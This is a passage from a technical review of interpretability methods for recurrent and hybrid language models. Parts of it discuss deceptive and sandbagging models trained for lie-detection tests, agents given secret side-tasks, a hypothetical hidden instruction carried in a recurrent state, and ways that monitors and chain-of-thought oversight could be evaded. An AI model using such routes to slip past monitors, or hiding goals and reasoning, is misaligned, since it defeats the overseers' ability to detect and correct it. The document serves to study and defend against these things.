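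Kimi K3's activations could be harder to read. The logit lens assumes that each layer adds to a single running sum, but K3's Attention Residuals give earlier layers' outputs different weights at different layers. A trained lens might adjust for some of this, but nobody appears to have published one for K3.

### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. A truth probe would be most useful when a model gives a wrong answer even though its activations represent the right one. To test probes in this situation, Paulo and colleagues repeated an experiment by Mallen and Belrose with "quirky" models, which answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors if it contains "Bob".

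They fine-tuned eleven quirky versions of Mamba 2.8b and eleven of BTLM 3b, the matched transformer from their steering tests. Each version learned a different task, such as judging a text's sentiment or checking a multiplication. The researchers trained the probes only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". Similarly, an overseer might be able to check a model's honest answers to easy questions but need the truth about hard ones.

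The table gives each probe's average AUROC over the eleven tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two methods find a direction in the activations without using labelled answers.

| Probing method | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
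| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

(For the third method, the paper's summary gives BTLM a score of 0.52, but its task-by-task scores average 0.71.)

Probes trained only on truthful contexts therefore recovered the right answer in Mamba at least as well as in the transformer, BTLM. This doesn't show that recurrent models are easier to read, because nearly half of Mamba's lead under logistic regression comes from multiplication, where it scored 0.83 and BTLM 0.48. The two were almost equal on sentiment, at 0.97 and 0.96, and both were at chance on squaring numbers. BTLM did slightly better in a related test, in which a detector had to flag probe outputs unlike those from honest contexts. Scores ranged from 0.76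 to 0.82 for Mamba and from 0.81 to 0.85 for BTLM.

Bosco and Srinivasan's harm detector still worked after they translated it from Llama to Falcon Mamba, which also suggests that simple probes can read recurrent models. But a model that errs whenever the name "Bob" appears is a crude stand-in for one that deceives its users.

### Do recurrent models and transformers learn the same features?

A probe finds one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits activations into thousands of features without being told what to look for. It first turns an activation x into a much longer list f, then rebuilds x from it:

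f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), with reconstruction x̂ = W_dec f

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active entries in f, so only a few entries are above zero for any token. Each entry is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to French text and another to closing brackets.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, with 24,576 features per layer in both. They ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. They also measured how much mismatch is inevitable because training is partly random.

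| What they compared Pythia's features with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders for the same model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia, trained with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each feature had twice as many candidates to match, which may have raised Mamba's figure slightly. Matched features also appeared at similar relative depths, and results with RWKV were similar.

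The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, both across architectures and between the two Pythias. Safety researchers care more about complex features, such as one for deception, but their similarity is harder to establish. The same study also found that circuits in the two models have broadly similar structures, with one difference in timing.

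In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement, with one exception. They compared a middle layer of Mamba-130M with a middle layer of Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair of features by the number of tokens that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. By their count, 99.98% of Mamba's features have an "aligned" counterpart in Pythia.

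That figure depends on calling any score above 0.35 aligned, a threshold the researchers chose after seeing the scores. If two features each respond to 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.35 means that both respond to about 519 of the same tokens, while only one responds to each of the other 962. The best match for every Mamba feature scored between 0.23 and 0.41. The lack of higher scores is odd, because features for single words or punctuation marks should match almost perfectly, as many did in Wang and colleagues' study. The researchers also didn't measure what unrelated features would score. If two unrelated features each responded to half of all tokens, they would score 0.33 by chance.

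The exception is a claim that Mamba groups some features differently. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish text. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to pack unrelated formatting details together.

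The difference in dictionary size offers a simpler explanation. Mamba's autoencoder had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768. An autoencoder with fewer features has to put more into each one, whatever the language model's architecture. The size difference could also have raised the number of matches, because there were more Pythia features that each Mamba feature could match. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They argue that the merged details are too consistently about formatting to result from a small dictionary alone, but they base this on a single pair of features and call it a hypothesis. Their autoencoders were also applied to the residual stream, so a mixed feature there isn't direct evidence that the recurrent state has reached its capacity.

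Wang and colleagues' study is the better evidence, since it used equal dictionaries and measured how much features vary between training runs. A larger comparison is now possible with Qwen's published autoencoders, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which cover every layer of three Qwen3 transformers and four Qwen3.5 hybrids and were all trained with the same method. Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B have residual vectors of the same length and autoencoders of the same size. A close match between their features would show that a modern hybrid learns much the same features as a transformer. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because the two models' training data also differ.

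### Reading what the model writes to its state

A residual-stream autoencoder describes a vector, while a Gated DeltaNet head writes outer products of keys and values into a matrix. An autoencoder could treat the matrix as a list of 16,384 numbers, but its features would not be outer products like the ones the head writes, so a researcher couldn't directly replace a write with a feature.

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) gave every feature the same form as a write. Each feature, which Young called an atom, is the outer product of two learned vectors of length 128, so it takes only 256 numbers. Young trained the autoencoders on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest hybrid in its family.

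In the main test, Young replaced one of the model's own writes with the atom most active at that token, let the model continue, and used KL divergence to measure how far its next-token probabilities moved. For comparison, Young also deleted the write or replaced it with a random atom. The table shows how often a learned atom changed the output less than deletion did.

| Model | Where Young tested it | Atom better than deletion |
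|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | One head in each of three layers | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | One head | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | One head | 48% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | One head | 45.3% |

Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test. In the first of the three Qwen layers, replacement moved the output by a median of 2.07, compared with 2.82 for deletion, so most of the disturbance remained. The atom did better in the middle layer, where the medians were 0.40 for replacement and 1.09 for deletion. The special shape of the atoms may not matter much. A simpler autoencoder, which treated the state as one long list and had its features reduced to outer products afterwards, scored 91.4% on the middle layer, compared with 91.2% for WriteSAE. In a separate comparison on Mamba-2, WriteSAE scored higher, with 82.9% against 76.3%.

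Young also derived a formula for how much an extra write changes the score of a given token later on:

change in score ≈ G (w·q)(v·u)

G is the fraction of the write that survives the forget gates until the later token. The atom consists of a key-like vector w and a value-like vector v. The later token's query is q, so w·q measures how strongly the layer reads the write, and v·u measures how much the result favours the token whose unembedding vector is u. For eight atoms in one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

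The formula can also steer the model's output. Young chose tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, computed the write that should favour each one, and added it at three consecutive positions at three times the usual strength. The chosen token then appeared in all of the 20-token continuations, up from a third without the edit. The edit never produced tokens unrelated to the context, and it had no effect in Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had already steered models through their states in 2024, though Young reports knowing of no earlier steering of this kind in a recurrent layer.

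WriteSAE has two weaknesses that would matter for a monitor built on it. First, when Young retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms came back in closely similar form, so a monitor based on particular atoms would need rebuilding after each retraining. Second, the method failed on Qwen3.5-4B even though that autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's did, so poor reconstruction wasn't the cause. Young suggests that future training should directly reward atoms that match the model's writes. Larger models may still respond to some edits of this kind, since strengthening features linked to sentence boundaries at a different layer of Qwen3.5-4B cut line breaks by a third.

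### Lie detectors on Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3

The strongest evidence on large hybrids comes from probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes are false. They tested the probes on nine hybrids, including Kimi K3, three Nemotron 3 models and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters. The training set had about 163,000 conversations, mostly adapted from existing datasets.

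One test used SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent carries out an ordinary task with tools and sometimes has secret instructions to do something else as well. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probe's score when the agent's answer was "No" with its score when the answer was "Yes". This let them check every step of a long task without relying on the agent's written reasoning.

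On the largest Qwen3.5, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. With thresholds set to flag 1% of innocent steps, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor reading the transcript. Probes also take much less compute to run than a second large model.

On all the large models tested except Kimi K3, simple and complex probes scored within 0.05 of each other. On K3, a set of linear probes scored 0.89, small neural networks reading the same activations scored 0.94, and two designs that combine many layers and tokens scored 0.98. Attention Residuals might explain this gap if they leave the relevant information spread across layers. The researchers didn't test that, and the two best designs also read more tokens, which might explain their higher scores instead. A developer who tried only a linear probe on K3 would underestimate how much information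 probes can extract from its activations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They trained some of these themselves and got the others from other researchers. A denial is a lie if the model has the goal and true if it doesn't, even when the wording is identical. Probes separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five of the eight models and about 0.82 for two more.

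But a much simpler method worked just as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe.

The probes reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the eighth model, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. *Did you lie?* (2026), which supplied seven of the models, warns that models built for such tests may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. That could explain the low score. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the hidden behaviour in the prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

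All nine models in the main comparison are hybrids, so the study shows that lie detection works on them but not whether it works better or worse than on transformers. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave, and a model that developed that goal on its own might represent it differently.

### What is still missing for the largest hybrids

Autoencoders for hybrids are now easy to find, but mainly for Qwen models. Besides *Qwen-Scope*, *REINS-SAE* provides them for two small Qwen3.5 models as part of research on steering refusals. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model, but only on programming text. All three read the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope*'s steering examples use Qwen3 transformers, so they don't show how well its features steer the hybrids. No autoencoders appear to have been published for Kimi K3 or Nemotron 3.

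Other tools describe activations in words. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They have revealed secrets that the other model learned in fine-tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues used oracles built for Qwen3.6-27B, a hybrid model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar public tool, Oracle Lens, on the same model. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model trained to describe an activation with another trained to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests this method only on Qwen3-8B, a transformer.

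Tools built for earlier Kimi models don't show whether the same methods work on K3. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in one overnight run, so doing this for a model that large is practical. But the K2 line came before Moonshot switched to a hybrid architecture, and NVIDIA (2026) lists the later Kimi K2.6 as a transformer with latent attention.

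The gap is wider for the recurrent state. WriteSAE's replacement test has succeeded only on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a way to interpret K3's state. Suppose K3 reads a web page containing a hidden instruction, stores the instruction in its recurrent state, and acts on it 50,000 tokens later. A residual-stream probe could detect the instruction when K3 reads the page or when a layer retrieves it from the state, but could easily miss it in between.

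## What takes the place of attention maps and circuits?

An attention map shows, for each token in a text, how much weight a transformer's attention head gives every earlier token. Researchers can set one of these weights to zero to see whether the answer depended on that earlier token. A recurrent layer has no such map because it blends every token into one state.

Researchers can still calculate how much each earlier token contributed, exactly for the recurrent update and approximately for a whole Mamba layer. Some circuits, small groups of components that together do one task, work much the same way in Mamba and transformers. In hybrids, the attention layers do most of the retrieval, but the recurrent layers help determine what they retrieve. In two small hybrids, the recurrent state also determined whether the model followed an instruction it could still quote.

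### Recovering the weights on paper

The Mamba update is h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t, with output y_t = C_t h_t. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives the output at the third token:

y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

Each token now has its own term. In general, the weight of token s on the output at token t is

weight(t, s) = C_t (A_t A_(t−1) ⋯ A_(s+1)) B_s

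Here is an example with a state of one number.

| Token | Input x | Share of old state kept, A | Write strength, B | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 + 1 = 4.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 + 1 = 3.3 |

If C_3 is 2, the output is 6.6. The final state of 3.3 doesn't show how much each token contributed to this output, but the formula does. The first token's weight is 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it contributes 3.6. The second has a weight of 0.1 and contributes 1, and the third has a weight of 1 and contributes 2. To remove the first token's effect on the output at the third, a researcher subtracts 3.6 from that output.

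*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) calls these weights hidden attention. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and don't have to add up to one. They also depend directly on the tokens in between. If the second token had kept only 10% of the state, the first token's weight would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1.

The same algebra works for the delta rule in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. A_t becomes the matrix (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) D_t, so a later token with the same key can erase an earlier token's weight almost completely.

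Hidden attention produces far more maps than anyone can inspect. Each Mamba channel has its own map, and a layer typically has about a hundred times as many channels as a transformer layer has heads. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers with 1,024 channels each, or about 49,000 maps for every text. Ali and colleagues averaged the maps within each layer, used the results to rank input words by importance, and tested whether the highly ranked words affected the answer. Mamba's maps scored 0.918, and an established method for transformers scored 0.920 on a Pythia model of similar size. The researchers caution against using such scores to compare architectures, but the maps do seem informative.

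### What hidden attention misses

The recurrent update is only one step in a Mamba layer. Before the update, a short convolution mixes each position with the three before it, and the layer applies the SiLU function to the result. After the update, the layer multiplies the output by a gate and then by another matrix. The x_1 in the formula is therefore already a mixture of tokens, and a large weight may have little effect if the gate's value is near zero.

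*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) follows each token's share through all of these steps. The split can't be exact because SiLU isn't additive. If two neighbouring tokens each contribute 1, SiLU of their sum is about 1.76, but SiLU of each one alone is about 0.73, which adds up to only 1.46. The other 0.30 belongs to neither token alone. LaTIM applies SiLU to each token's part separately, so its split is approximate.

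The researchers tested this on small models they had trained to copy a string of 50 tokens, where the source of each copied token is known. LaTIM identified the sources with an AUROC of 0.98 on Mamba-2, compared with 0.79 for hidden attention. On the original Mamba, the scores were closer, at 0.88 and 0.84. LaTIM was also much better at matching words in German sentences to their English translations. In both tests, the researchers used the layer where the pattern was clearest, but someone investigating an unexpected answer would not know in advance which layer that was.

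A developer could avoid the approximation by removing SiLU from this step. Pitorro and Treviso did this in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, then trained it further. The split became exact, and the model's translation score hardly changed, from 83.4 to 83.3. They suggest that LaTIM could extend to DeltaNet, but they tested only Mamba models.

### The induction circuit and its off-by-one version

If a text mentions "Harlan Pruitt" and later repeats "Harlan", a language model will probably predict "Pruitt". The circuit that continues such patterns is called the induction circuit, and in transformers it mainly uses two attention heads. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Pruitt" also records that "Harlan" came just before. At the second "Harlan", the other head attends to the position with that record and makes "Pruitt" more likely as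 the next token.

Wang and colleagues, who compared the features of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, also looked for this circuit in Mamba. They ran the model on a text with a repeated pattern and on a version with a different second token. They copied individual internal values from the altered run into the original one to see which changed the prediction. Copying the state in layer 17 of 24 changed it most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers had almost none.

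Mamba's circuit works the same way as the transformer's, but it stores the pair of names one position later. In "Harlan Pruitt said", the important write happens at "said". This is possible because the convolution's four-token window still includes both names there. The window also includes both names at "Pruitt", and the researchers don't know why Mamba doesn't store the pair at that position. They saw signs of the same delay in a task about which person a sentence refers to.

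This off-by-one pattern could mislead someone who applies a transformer method without adjusting it. Editing the recurrent write at "Pruitt" would miss the write that matters, and hidden attention would point to "said" instead of "Pruitt".

Larger models also share a circuit for multiple-choice questions. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) calls it gather-and-aggregate. A gather head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an aggregate head then picks out the relevant option. In a shortened version of Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a single head of either kind reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 66% to about 25%, which is chance level.

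The recurrent models spread this work over more heads. The table shows how many aggregate heads the researchers kept in each shortened model and how much of the original MMLU score that model retained.

| Model | Type | Aggregate heads kept | MMLU score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | Mamba | 4 | 86% |

Llamba was trained to imitate Llama, so its similar circuit is unsurprising. Falcon Mamba is better evidence that the two architectures arrive at the same solution. But its hidden attention is smoother, and its aggregate heads also pick up tokens near the target token. This probably contributes to recurrent models' poor recall.

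### Where Mamba stores facts, and how they reach the answer

Researchers have located facts in transformers with a method called activation patching. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played". They ran Mamba on this prompt, then on one with a different athlete, and restored individual activations from the first run to see which brought back "basketball". The activations that did so were at the last token of the name in the early-to-middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Earlier work had found the same two places in GPT models.

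Researchers could also edit facts in Mamba with ROME, a method developed for GPT models. ROME treats a weight matrix as a lookup table and adds one entry to it, for example to make a model output that Jordan played soccer. In a transformer, ROME edits a feed-forward network. Mamba has no feed-forward networks, so the researchers tried other matrices. Edits worked best on the matrix that produces each block's output, where they succeeded across a range of layers. Edits to the other two matrices were less reliable, and in early layers, edits to one of them often changed unrelated facts as well.

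Sen Sharma and colleagues traced how a fact reaches the answer by blocking information from chosen tokens to all later ones. They thought the SiLU step made it difficult to cut a single link between two tokens. Their results suggest that very early layers gather a multi-token name into its last token, and that layers 43 to 48 pass it on to the rest of the prompt.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut individual links between tokens by setting the corresponding hidden attention weights to zero in nine consecutive layers. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly. In Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, cutting the final token's link to the subject (such as "Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by") in the later middle layers made the right answer much less likely.

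Other links differed between the models. GPT-2 relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, while the Mamba models didn't. GPT-2 also used the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", mainly in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models used them in later ones. Llama 3 and Mistral behaved like GPT-2, so these differences are less likely to be peculiar to GPT-2.

The cuts are imprecise because the convolution has already copied part of each token into the next three positions. Some information about "Beats Music" may therefore survive at "is owned by", which could be one reason those words matter later in Mamba. It also remains unexplained why cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been.

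Endy and colleagues also found that the slowest-fading third of Mamba's channels carried nearly all the information from the subject. Cutting only those channels had about the same effect as cutting all the channels, and cutting the fastest-fading third had almost no effect.

### Do a hybrid's attention layers do all the retrieval?

Several groups have disabled the attention layers in hybrid models to see what the models can do without them. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba Mini 1.6. With all attention heads switched off, every model scored 0% at finding a sentence hidden in a long text, and repeating the text and question didn't help. The smaller RecurrentGemma's accuracy was 50.3% with normal attention, 3.7% when attention to the hidden sentence was blocked while the model answered, and 85.7% when attention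 was limited to that sentence.

Michalak and Abreu also report that about 15% of the heads are enough for near-perfect retrieval. That figure is uncertain, because they also say Jamba's accuracy declined once fewer than 27 of the 32 heads in each layer remained. But Bick and colleagues' results also suggest that a small number of heads are important. When they disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its average on other knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

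In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this concentration to design a new kind of hybrid at Alibaba. They converted a small Qwen3 transformer by keeping softmax attention only in the heads that mattered most for retrieval and using linear attention in the rest. With seven linear heads for every softmax head, the model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for every softmax layer.

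Recurrent layers matter more than attention for predicting ordinary text. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that removing the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5 hurt next-token prediction more than removing attention did, although removing attention hurt retrieval more. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports the same result for next-token prediction in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1.

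Later experiments show that recurrent layers can also contribute to retrieval, so Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that it depends exclusively on attention does not hold for hybrids in general. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To locate the ball, a model must first link it to Alice and then find her location. In most of the hybrids they examined, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward until an attention layer used it to find "garden". In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the rise towards the answer, although only four of its 28 token mixers are attention layers.

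The researchers then tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer by replacing their states with states from a story in which Alice is in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the likelihood of "kitchen" relative to "garden" by a factor of up to 2.7. Those layers can therefore retrieve a fact from their own state, although in normal use the effect was too small to change the model's first choice.

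Both groups tested RecurrentGemma-9B and found no such lookup. Architecture doesn't fully explain which models have this ability, because Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 has it but the larger model that NVIDIA cut down to create Nemotron-Nano does not.

### What the recurrent layers ask for

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that recurrent layers largely build the query an attention head searches with. They gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values.

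In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first appeared at layer 19, an attention layer. The researchers ran a prompt about one word, copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19, and inserted it at the final token of a prompt about another word. The model then answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. Copying only the states of the three layers before layer 19 worked equally well, so those states already held the target of the search.

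Simply removing the three layers would have hidden their importance, because accuracy stayed at 100%. Layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers found the answer instead. In the smallest Granite model, which lacks such a backup, accuracy fell to zero.

The same computation can work in a different architecture. The researchers replaced the corresponding Mamba-2 layers in Granite with Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen, adding only fitted linear maps to translate between the models. Accuracy recovered to between 92% and 94%, compared with at most 24% when a linear map alone replaced the layers. In the larger Qwen3.5 models (27 and 35 billion parameters), no single group of recurrent layers controlled the answer, so this circuit may be harder to find in a frontier hybrid.

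An attention map from a hybrid therefore shows exactly which token a head attended to, but not how the recurrent layers directed the head to that token.

### Remembering an instruction without following it

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory more directly in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a short context, then erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question.

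With only the KV cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving items from a list or dictionary, but with only the recurrent state they retrieved nothing. The result reversed for instructions in the context to answer in a particular language. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with only the recurrent state, compared with about 1% with only the cache. With only the cache, a model could identify the requested language as French and still answer a greeting in English.

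Erasing one memory puts a model in an unnatural condition, since it normally updates both together. The researchers therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another, which left both memories intact. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first context in the language requested by the second.

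If this holds for other instructions, tests of recall could miss a serious failure. Le Mercier and colleagues found that hostile phrases mostly left hybrids' recall intact, but a phrase that disrupted the recurrent state might stop a model from following a rule it could still repeat word for word. Bosco and Srinivasan's finding that Zamba2's refusals depend more on its Mamba layers makes this more plausible. So far, the evidence covers only instructions about language and persona, in short contexts and small models. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a safety rule, such as never revealing account details.

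### Which transformer findings depend on attention?

Findings from transformers about what a model computes have mostly carried over to Mamba, including where facts are stored, whether they can be edited, and the basic structure of the induction circuit. None of these seems to need softmax attention, although researchers may have to look in a different matrix or one token position later. The evidence comes mainly from simple tasks and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

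Findings about attention weights are less general. Heads seem to put so much weight on the first token because the softmax forces their weights to add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Precise lookup by a single head also depends on attention, and recurrent models do it less precisely and need more heads.

Cutting the attention link to an earlier token in a hybrid doesn't rule out that token's influence, because the same information may also travel through the recurrent state. A monitor that only checked whether an agent's attention moved to a suspicious web page could miss information carried this way. It would also need to track the recurrent layers with something like LaTIM, but nobody appears to have tested LaTIM on a large hybrid.

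## Can they reason further without writing it down?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read these steps and flag signs of misbehaviour. This works best when the model can't do the reasoning without writing it down, because it then has to work out any plan that takes many steps in text the monitor can read.

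In theory, recurrent layers weaken this safeguard a little. Mamba has much the same limits as a transformer. Delta-rule layers, which Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use, could track changes that a transformer would have to write down, but they can't work through an arbitrarily long plan without writing it down. The concern is much stronger for models that run their layers in a loop or reason in vectors instead of words.

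### Why transformers have to write down long reasoning

A model may reveal its plans simply because it tends to think out loud. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives examples of misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A model could lose this habit, for instance if it learned that someone was reading. Monitoring is more dependable on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

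Such tasks exist because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. Later tokens can use what layer 20 computed only from layer 21 upwards. A model with 60 layers can therefore pass a result through at most 60 layers in a row, however long the prompt is. To build on the final result, it has to write a token, which then enters at the bottom layer.

This ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. A model could write harmless-looking steps while working out the harmful part in its activations, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

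Korbak and colleagues warn that new architectures could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. They cite models that reason in vectors as examples, but not Mamba or linear attention. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) extends the warning to recurrent architectures and suggests that developers may want to avoid them for this reason.

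### Why Mamba's recurrence adds so little

In a recurrent layer, the state at token 500 depends on the state at token 499, and so on back to the start, so a single layer performs a chain of 500 updates. As in a transformer, a higher layer's result can reach a lower layer only through the next written token. Recurrence could therefore let a model reason further only if the chain of updates within a layer did a lot of sequential computation.

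In older recurrent networks it could. Each update applied a nonlinear function to the state, so the network could in principle take one new step of reasoning at every token. Mamba's update is linear in the state, which is far more restrictive. Suppose the state is a single number h. One token changes it to 0.5h + 3, and the next multiplies the result by 0.8 and adds 1. Together they give

0.8(0.5h + 3) + 1 = 0.4h + 3.4

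The two updates have merged into a single update of the same form. A computer can merge the updates for tokens 1 and 2 while it merges those for tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. A million updates take only 20 rounds of merging, so they don't amount to a million steps of reasoning.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) made this limit precise by proving that Mamba and its predecessor S4 can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Others had already shown the same for transformers.

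Tracking five balls through a series of swaps, such as "swap balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5", probably lies outside the class. If it does, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can get every such series right. The same limit applies to following chess moves that name only the squares, and to working out what some computer programs do. Experiments agreed with the theory. A simple nonlinear network with one layer learned to combine rearrangements, while transformers, S4 and Mamba did not learn it with any fixed number of layers.

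Mamba's update can fade each entry of the state, but it can't swap two entries. One layer was enough once each token could mix the entries. The delta rule is a way to do this that takes little computation.

### What the delta rule adds

A delta-rule layer subtracts β times what its state holds for the current key before it writes a new value. If the new value is 0 and the state does not decay, a number s stored for that key becomes (1 − β)s. Setting β to 1 erases the number, and setting it to 2 reverses its sign.

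A layer could use this to track a light switch. The state starts at 1, each token that flips the switch uses β = 2, and all other tokens use β = 0. After a thousand tokens, the sign shows whether the number of flips was even or odd, a property called parity. Mamba can't do this by changing the sign of its state, because the numbers it multiplies by are always positive. (The sparse parity task that Park and colleagues' Mamba learned was easier, because only two values counted.)

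The same operation can swap two balls. Let the state hold 7 for the left position and 3 for the right, and let the key be k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the update gives

s′ = s − 2k(k·s) = (7, 3) − (4, −4) = (3, 7)

One layer can therefore follow any series of swaps if each token describes a single swap. Tracking is harder when one token can rearrange several objects at once. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) lists how many layers are known to be enough for various tasks, both for Gated DeltaNet (with β allowed to reach 2) and for the paper's own extension of Kimi Delta Attention.

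| What the model tracks | Gated DeltaNet | Complex KDA |
|---|---|---|
| A switch with two positions | 1 layer | 1 layer |
| A counter that starts over, such as the day of the week | 2 layers | 1 layer |
| Any rearrangement of four objects | 4 layers | 1 layer |
| Any rearrangement of five or more objects | 4 layers | 3 layers |

Complex KDA needs fewer layers because its gate can also be negative. A gate value of −1 reflects the state along one axis, and the delta rule with β = 2 reflects it along the direction of the key. Together, the two reflections rotate the state by twice the angle between that axis and the key. If the angle is about 25.7 degrees, each token rotates the state by about 51.4 degrees and the state returns to its starting position after seven tokens, so it can be used to count the days of the week.

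Standard KDA keeps its gate positive and β no higher than 1, so one update can shrink a stored number but can't reverse its sign. Developers could easily change this design choice. Siems and colleagues found that, in models with 1.3 billion parameters, Complex KDA did about as well as standard KDA at language modelling and ran at 96% to 97% of standard KDA's speed.

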